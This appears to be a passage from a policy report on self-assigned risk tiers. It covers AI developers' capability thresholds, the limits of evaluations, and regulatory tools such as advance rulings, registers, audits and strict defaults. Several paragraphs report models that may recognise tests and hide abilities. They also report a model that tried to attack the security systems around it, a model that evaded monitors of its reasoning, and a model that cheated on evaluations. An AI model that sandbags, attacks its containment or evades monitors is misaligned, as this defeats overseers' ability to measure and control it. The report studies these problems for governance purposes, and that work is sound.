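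Critics think OpenAI should have used the Critical level earlier. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Fortune in July that the model in the Hugging Face incident already seemed to meet the definition of Critical, and Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project agreed. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the incident and that it had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

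One break-in doesn't show that a model can attack "many" hardened systems, so the critics' case is stronger under the second condition. That case depends on whether Hugging Face was a hardened target and whether the attack was novel, and OpenAI's framework leaves both judgements to OpenAI. The company has also said that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. That matters for judging the safeguards, but a capability level is supposed to describe what the model can do without them.

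### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's hardest decision in 2026 was whether AI had made its research dramatically faster. Its threshold is met if a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, provided the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automated research and likely to lead to further acceleration.

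Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times as effective each year, a doubled pace would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective in one year.

Anthropic revised the threshold on 8 July to settle a difficult case. Suppose progress would have slowed to a factor of three a year without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to nine. AI has doubled the pace, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but the company is moving no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, since the trend might continue without accelerating. The reasoning is sensible, but Anthropic made the change one week before the assessment date for the models in its August Risk Report.

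The public version of that report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. That is 1.5% below the threshold, too close for such a rough estimate to settle the question. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

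On 9 November the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that the model did not seem to meet the threshold. The next day Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The declaration appeared in an amendment to its share-offering prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which may have given the company an extra reason to disclose.

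The two statements are compatible because Anthropic can meet the threshold through the pace it expects across several models. But the rule requiring outside review refers to a model that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic has not named such a model. The company says it is still evaluating the implications.

### Why a developer's tests can read too low

Testers may fail to get a model's best performance out of it. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought a large underestimate unlikely. Repeated attempts can matter a great deal. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is

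1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

A tester who allows one attempt per task will record a success rate of about 10%, but an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked can keep trying.

The developer also chooses the score that counts as dangerous, and a short test can put a model on the wrong side of it. Suppose a level begins at 50% on a test with 20 tasks. A model whose true success rate is 60% would score below 50% in about one run in eight. A developer can make this error less likely by adding tasks, lowering the cut-off, or using several kinds of evidence, as OpenAI did for Astra.

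A test also can't show how far a model's abilities extend once the model scores 100%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Up to six months can pass between Anthropic's Risk Reports. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between, but it decides what counts as significant.

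Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. It could then hide an ability and be assigned too low a level, or behave unusually well and make its safeguards look more effective than they are. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its analysis that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reported more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

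This makes good behaviour harder to interpret. Before the first Astra release, OpenAI set traps in its hardest hacking tasks to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra may be much better aligned, or it may have detected the traps more often. Researchers can look for clues in a model's written reasoning, but the November system card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors of that reasoning in some tests.

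### What outside evaluators could check

The developer is still better placed than anyone else to find a dangerous ability. It can test unfinished models, remove safeguards, compare training runs and ask the staff who built the model. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it had ten business days of access through an interface that showed the model's reasoning. It based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR was not paid for the work, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

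Evaluators have sometimes had enough information to disagree with developers. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report afterwards. Outside review can therefore improve the argument for a level, even though METR cannot change the level.

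Evaluators can also test whether a model is underperforming on purpose. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and judged that the model probably wasn't doing so, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI answered a checklist about the evaluation, which made METR more confident in its results. METR couldn't have verified all those answers from the model's outputs, so this check depended partly on OpenAI's honesty.

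More access can bring more restrictions on what an evaluator may publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto the review but made no redactions. METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions about risk. However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster, so readers could not check much of METR's reasoning.

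An evaluator also depends on employees who are free to explain what the documents leave out. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

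The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, all three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The public evidence doesn't settle whether they shared something they shouldn't have. Even if OpenAI's account is right, other employees may now tell evaluators less unless the company makes clear what they can discuss.

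## Advance rulings, registers and audits that correct a self-assigned tier

Outsiders can still check the tiers that companies choose for themselves. An official can rule on a doubtful product before it is sold. Legislators can require companies to report or publish their choices, or can presume that a product belongs in the strict tier until the company shows otherwise. Inspectors can audit a sample of products, and an authority can move a product to another tier. Governments have tried most of these methods on AI, exports or food.

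### A ruling on request

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Its strict tier for AI products, "high-impact" AI, covers listed uses such as medical devices, loan assessments and recruitment. Under Article 33, a company must judge before launch whether its system is high-impact, and may ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm its judgment if it is unsure, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. Under a November 2025 draft of the implementing decree, officials would consider the area of use, the severity of the risk and the threat to fundamental rights, and reply within 30 days, Asia Business Daily reported. Large foreign firms make the request through a local representative, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The ministry does not seem to have published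 how many companies have asked.

US export control has a similar option. Exporters can classify many products themselves to find out whether they need a licence, or they can ask the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security for an official classification. The applicant recommends a classification or explains which ambiguity prevented it from choosing one. This saves officials time, but they start from the exporter's preferred answer. Nobody may cite the ruling as evidence that the government has decided the export rules cover the product. Similarly, the FDA's answers to 513(g) requests about device classes don't give permission to sell.

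A company that expects an unfavourable ruling can simply not ask for one. Rulings are therefore much better at correcting honest mistakes than at catching evasion, although a vendor that could have had an answer in a month will find it harder to claim later that it was confused. A company can also get a favourable ruling on an incomplete description. Suppose a vendor asks the Korean ministry about software that lists job applications by date, receives confirmation that it is not high-impact, and adds a relevance score six months later. The confirmation no longer fits the product, but the vendor may still show it to customers. The ministry could prevent this by tying each ruling to a stated set of features.

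### Compulsory notice of the chosen tier

Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, according to *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026), a translation on the government's news portal. The law sorts lawful AI systems into three risk tiers. According to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, the provider chooses the tier before anyone uses the system. For a medium- or high-risk system, the provider must also prepare a file on the classification and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology. A business that deploys the system inherits the tier, but must reassess it after materially changing the system or its use.

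These notices can help the ministry find high-risk systems that providers have called medium-risk. They don't help it find providers that wrongly choose the low tier, because those providers send no notice. EU legislators came closer to solving this problem by making providers register products that they claim are exempt. The drawback of requiring notice of low-tier claims is that officials would receive a great many correct notices, since most AI products belong in a low tier.

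US exporters of certain encryption products must email the government a yearly spreadsheet of the products they have classified themselves. They can leave out a product only if they have submitted it for official classification, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual self-classification*. Either way, the government learns of the product, but a spreadsheet row holds too little detail for an official to verify a classification, and a company that believes its product falls outside the encryption rules has no reason to list it.

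### Food ingredients that companies declare safe

Since 1958, US law has required a company to get FDA approval before using a new food additive, unless experts generally recognise the ingredient as safe under its intended conditions of use. Congress had ingredients such as salt and vinegar in mind when it wrote this exemption. The company decides for itself whether its ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), and doesn't have to tell the FDA.

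Companies have sent the FDA voluntary notices since 1998. The FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, a 2026 economic analysis, counts 1,309 of them up to March 2025. The agency had closed 1,215 of these. It had no questions about 961 (79%), found the evidence insufficient in 23 (2%), and stopped evaluating the other 231 (19%) at the company's request.

A company can withdraw its notice when the FDA raises concerns and still sell the ingredient. *Secret GRAS*, a report by the campaign group EWG, describes how the maker of the memory supplement Prevagen did this with a jellyfish protein. The company sent a notice in 2015 that included 2,200 reports of health problems, and withdrew it after the FDA asked questions. According to EWG, the company now describes the product as "self-affirmed GRAS" and sells it for use in protein shakes.

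Nobody knows how many ingredients companies have declared safe without telling the FDA. A 2011 study, based partly on interviews with people in the food industry, estimated about 1,000. The FDA treats that as the minimum and 3,000 as the maximum. If the number is 2,000, the midpoint, companies have notified the agency of only about 40% of their safety conclusions. These figures leave out 1,740 flavourings that are in use because a trade association's expert panel judged them safe.

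If the 2,000 undisclosed conclusions had the same review outcomes as the notified ones, about 420 would end in a withdrawal or a finding of insufficient evidence. The true number could be higher, because a company with weak evidence has more reason not to file a notice. It could also be lower, because a withdrawn notice doesn't prove that an ingredient is in the wrong tier, and some companies file more than once. A Japanese company withdrew notices for the same substance in 2008 and 2015.

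EWG identified 111 undisclosed ingredients by name and found 49 of them on the labels of thousands of products. It acknowledges that being on its list does not make an ingredient harmful. Labels often don't show whether a product contains a version of the ingredient that the FDA knows about, so EWG may have counted some products wrongly.

### Who made the safety decisions

The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013) describes a 2013 study of 451 GRAS decisions from 1997 to 2012, which found that the manufacturer's own employee had made 22% of them. *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) examined 403 notices from 2015 to 2020 and found that manufacturers had relied on their own employees in 30%, on an employee of a hired consulting firm in 13%, and on an expert panel in 57%.

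Seven experts held 46% of the 732 panel seats, and some consulting firms put their own staff on panels they had organised. In 2017 the FDA published draft advice on avoiding conflicts of interest, but Matouskova and colleagues found that none of the panels from the next three years followed it.

They interpret the repeated appointments as a sign that these experts usually agree with the company. That is plausible and matches what happened with pollution auditors in Gujarat, but they did not test it by comparing the seven experts' conclusions with other people's. The repeated appointments may also reflect a shortage of qualified toxicologists. Both studies cover only decisions that companies chose to show the FDA, so they provide no direct evidence about conflicts in undisclosed decisions.

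### The proposal to make notice compulsory

The US government has had compulsory notice on its regulatory agenda since 2025. On 10 August 2026 the FDA's parent department, HHS, announced a proposed rule that would require companies to notify the FDA of their GRAS conclusions, with some exceptions. The public can comment until 9 December. If the FDA adopts the proposal unchanged, the rule will take effect 60 days after publication and companies will have another 18 months to comply, according to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?*. During the first year, companies could file a shorter notice without safety data for ingredients already on sale.

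Companies would still decide whether an ingredient is GRAS. AGG's *Self-GRAS No More?* points out that they could start selling it before filing a notice and keep selling it during the FDA's review. The law firm also expects a court challenge, because the FDA said in 2016 that it had no express authority to require notices.

The FDA estimates the rule's cost at about $10.5 million a year and says it lacks the data to put a dollar value on the benefits. Critics doubt that the agency could handle the extra work. *A Regulatory Mirage* (Ronholm, 2026), an analysis for Consumer Reports, cites media reports in which FDA staff warned that they had too few people to carry out the rule. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official who now runs a consumer group, told PBS that the change was "something of a step forward", though a smaller one than the government suggests.

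### A public register

Before putting an automated decision system into use, a Canadian federal agency must complete the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The resulting score determines which of four impact levels applies. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the agency must then meet that level's requirements, publish the results and update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change.

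Critics can challenge a tier more easily when the questionnaire answers are published along with the label. If an agency says that its benefits software has little effect on applicants' incomes, someone who lost a payment can dispute that answer. The tool calculates the level, so officials can't change how much each answer counts, but they still choose the answers.

An agency can also reach a lower level through its answers about safeguards. If it earns at least 80% of the available points for risk reduction, the tool takes 15% off its risk score. A system that scores 55% would normally be at level 3, which starts just above 50%, but the deduction puts it at level 2. This is reasonable if the safeguards work, but if the agency mostly hasn't put them into practice, the system has the wrong level and fewer duties.

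Peer review begins at level 2, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. An agency that wrongly scores its system at level 1 therefore avoids review by experts who might have noticed the error, much as a European manufacturer avoids review by a notified body by placing its device in class I. The public can read the level 1 assessment only if the agency publishes it.

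An agency can keep a system out of the register by deciding that the directive doesn't cover it. The directive applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. "Support" is much broader than New York City's "substantially assist", so a system can be covered even if an official makes the final decision. Even so, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists scope, peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges.

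*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that the employment and transport departments, Veterans Affairs and the federal police have all used the assessment. The officials in charge have revised its criteria and scoring several times, so two similar systems assessed years apart could receive different levels. A government agency has less to gain from a low level than a vendor does, because it has no sales to lose while it completes the extra work a higher level requires. A questionnaire that works for agencies might therefore get less honest answers from companies.

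### Random audits

Suppose companies have declared 10,000 systems exempt from a strict tier and 600 of the declarations are wrong. An authority that audits 200 of them at random will find about 12 of the wrong ones, and a company with one system has a 2% chance of being audited.

Whether 2% is enough depends on the company's size. Under the EU's maximum fines, it should deter the firm with €1 billion in turnover, which breaks even at 0.7% to 1.1%, but it will make almost no difference to the small firm with €5 million, which breaks even at 59% to 68%. Since the July 2026 cut in fines, 2% is also too low to deter the small mid-cap, whose break-even point rose from 2.1% or less to at least 6.7%. If authorities could prove intent in only one case in ten, these audits would not deter the large firm either.

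To deter the small firm with random audits alone, the authority would have to examine at least 5,900 of the 10,000 systems. If it kept to 200 audits, the fine would have to be 49 times the cost of compliance, or €10.6 million to €15.6 million, which is two to three times the firm's annual turnover. Repeating the audits every year for ten years would raise the firm's chance of being audited at least once to 18%, still far too low.

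Random audits are more useful for measuring how often companies choose the wrong tier. If 6% of declarations were wrong, about 95% of random samples of 200 would contain between 6 and 18 wrong ones, so the authority's estimate of the error rate would probably fall between 3% and 9%. Neither the EU nor New York City has such an estimate for its AI rules.

### Audits aimed at suspicious declarations

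Complaints and register data would help the authority find more errors with the same number of audits. It could look for entries whose stated purpose doesn't fit the exemption they claim, perhaps using a language model to sort all 10,000. Suppose it flags 1,000 systems, including 300 of the 600 that are misclassified.

| How the authority divides 200 audits | Wrong declarations found | Chance of an audit if flagged | Chance of an audit if not flagged |
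|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 12 | 2% | 2% |
| All on flagged systems | 60 | 20% | 0% |
| 100 on flagged systems, 100 on the rest | 33 | 10% | 1.1% |

Auditing only flagged systems finds five times as many errors as auditing at random, but a company that avoids being flagged then faces no risk of an audit. It can avoid attention by writing a bland register entry, and if it sells hiring software, few rejected applicants will know enough to complain. Splitting the audits equally between flagged and randomly chosen systems finds 27 fewer errors than auditing only flagged ones, but it keeps an unflagged large firm's audit risk just above the break-even point for assigning itself too low a tier.

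Even a 20% chance of an audit is far too low for fines to deter the small firm, but it might be enough if an order to withdraw its product would cost the firm €1 million.

An authority that relied only on targeted audits would also be unable to measure the overall error rate. It would find 30% of audited systems in the wrong tier, when the true figure for all declarations was 6%.

Neither kind of audit covers a system whose vendor never declared it, such as a ranking tool sold as "career analytics". The authority would have to look for such products elsewhere, and could start with vendors' websites and other marketing, because AI vendors have to tell customers what their products do. In the food industry, EWG cites two protein makers that publicly announced their "self-affirmed" GRAS status in 2024 and 2025 although they had not notified the FDA.

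### A strict default in case of doubt

Under a strict default, a product belongs in the higher tier unless the company shows that it qualifies for the lower one. The FDA, for example, automatically places new types of medical device in Class III, the highest-risk class. Food law has a similar rule on paper, because an ingredient is not "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) unless there is a reasonable certainty that it is harmless. But the company judges whether that certainty exists, so it can avoid the default if it is confident that its ingredient is safe.

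A default is harder to avoid if it depends on something outsiders can check, such as whether the FDA has received a notice. In July 2026 the government's regulatory agenda included such a default for food, a presumption that a use is not GRAS if the company hasn't notified the FDA, according to Venable's *New Details Emerge on FDA's GRAS Rulemaking* (2026). The rule proposed in August is weaker because a missing notice would not by itself count against an ingredient, as Venable's *A Paradigm Shift, FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification* (2026) explains. The FDA would consider it only when choosing which ingredients to review, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026). Ronholm argues that a missing notice should trigger immediate action.

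The stronger rule would also have misclassified some ingredients. If companies missed the deadline for all 2,000 undisclosed ingredients, the presumption would put every one in the strict tier. About 1,580 would have passed review if they had received clean replies at the same rate as current notices. Most companies would presumably file a notice to avoid this, and a company with weak evidence could file one with little detail. A presumption based on notice therefore gets products onto the register, but officials still have to read the notices.

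An AI law could similarly presume that an unregistered hiring tool is high-risk. An authority that found one would then not have to prove the tool's tier, and the vendor would have to explain why it never registered the tool.

### Power to reclassify

An audit or complaint achieves little unless someone can then change the tier. Article 80 of the EU AI Act lets market surveillance authorities do this for products that providers have declared exempt.

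South Korea's minister has a less direct way to correct a wrong tier. DLA Piper's list of the duties that the minister can investigate includes putting safety measures in place for high-impact AI but not the Article 33 duty to classify the system. The minister would therefore have to establish that the system is high-impact, show that the safety measures are missing and order the company to add them. A company can be fined up to KRW 30 million (roughly €18,000) for ignoring the order, and up to the same amount for failing to tell users that a system is high-impact.

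Such small fines do little to deter under-classification. If the high-impact duties cost a company KRW 100 million, and being caught means paying that plus a fine of KRW 30 million, under-classifying saves money on average unless the chance of being caught exceeds 77%. In September 2025 the ministry also planned a guidance period before it imposed any fines, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. A company could therefore choose the lower tier and comply only when ordered to, unless it feared a suspension or bad publicity more than the fine.

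The FDA can decide at any time that a food ingredient is not "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), but it first has to know that companies are using it. In 2022 nearly 400 people became seriously ill after eating products made with tara flour, a protein-rich ingredient whose makers had never sent the agency a notice. The FDA learned of the possible danger from the illnesses and took until 2024 to announce that tara flour was not GRAS.
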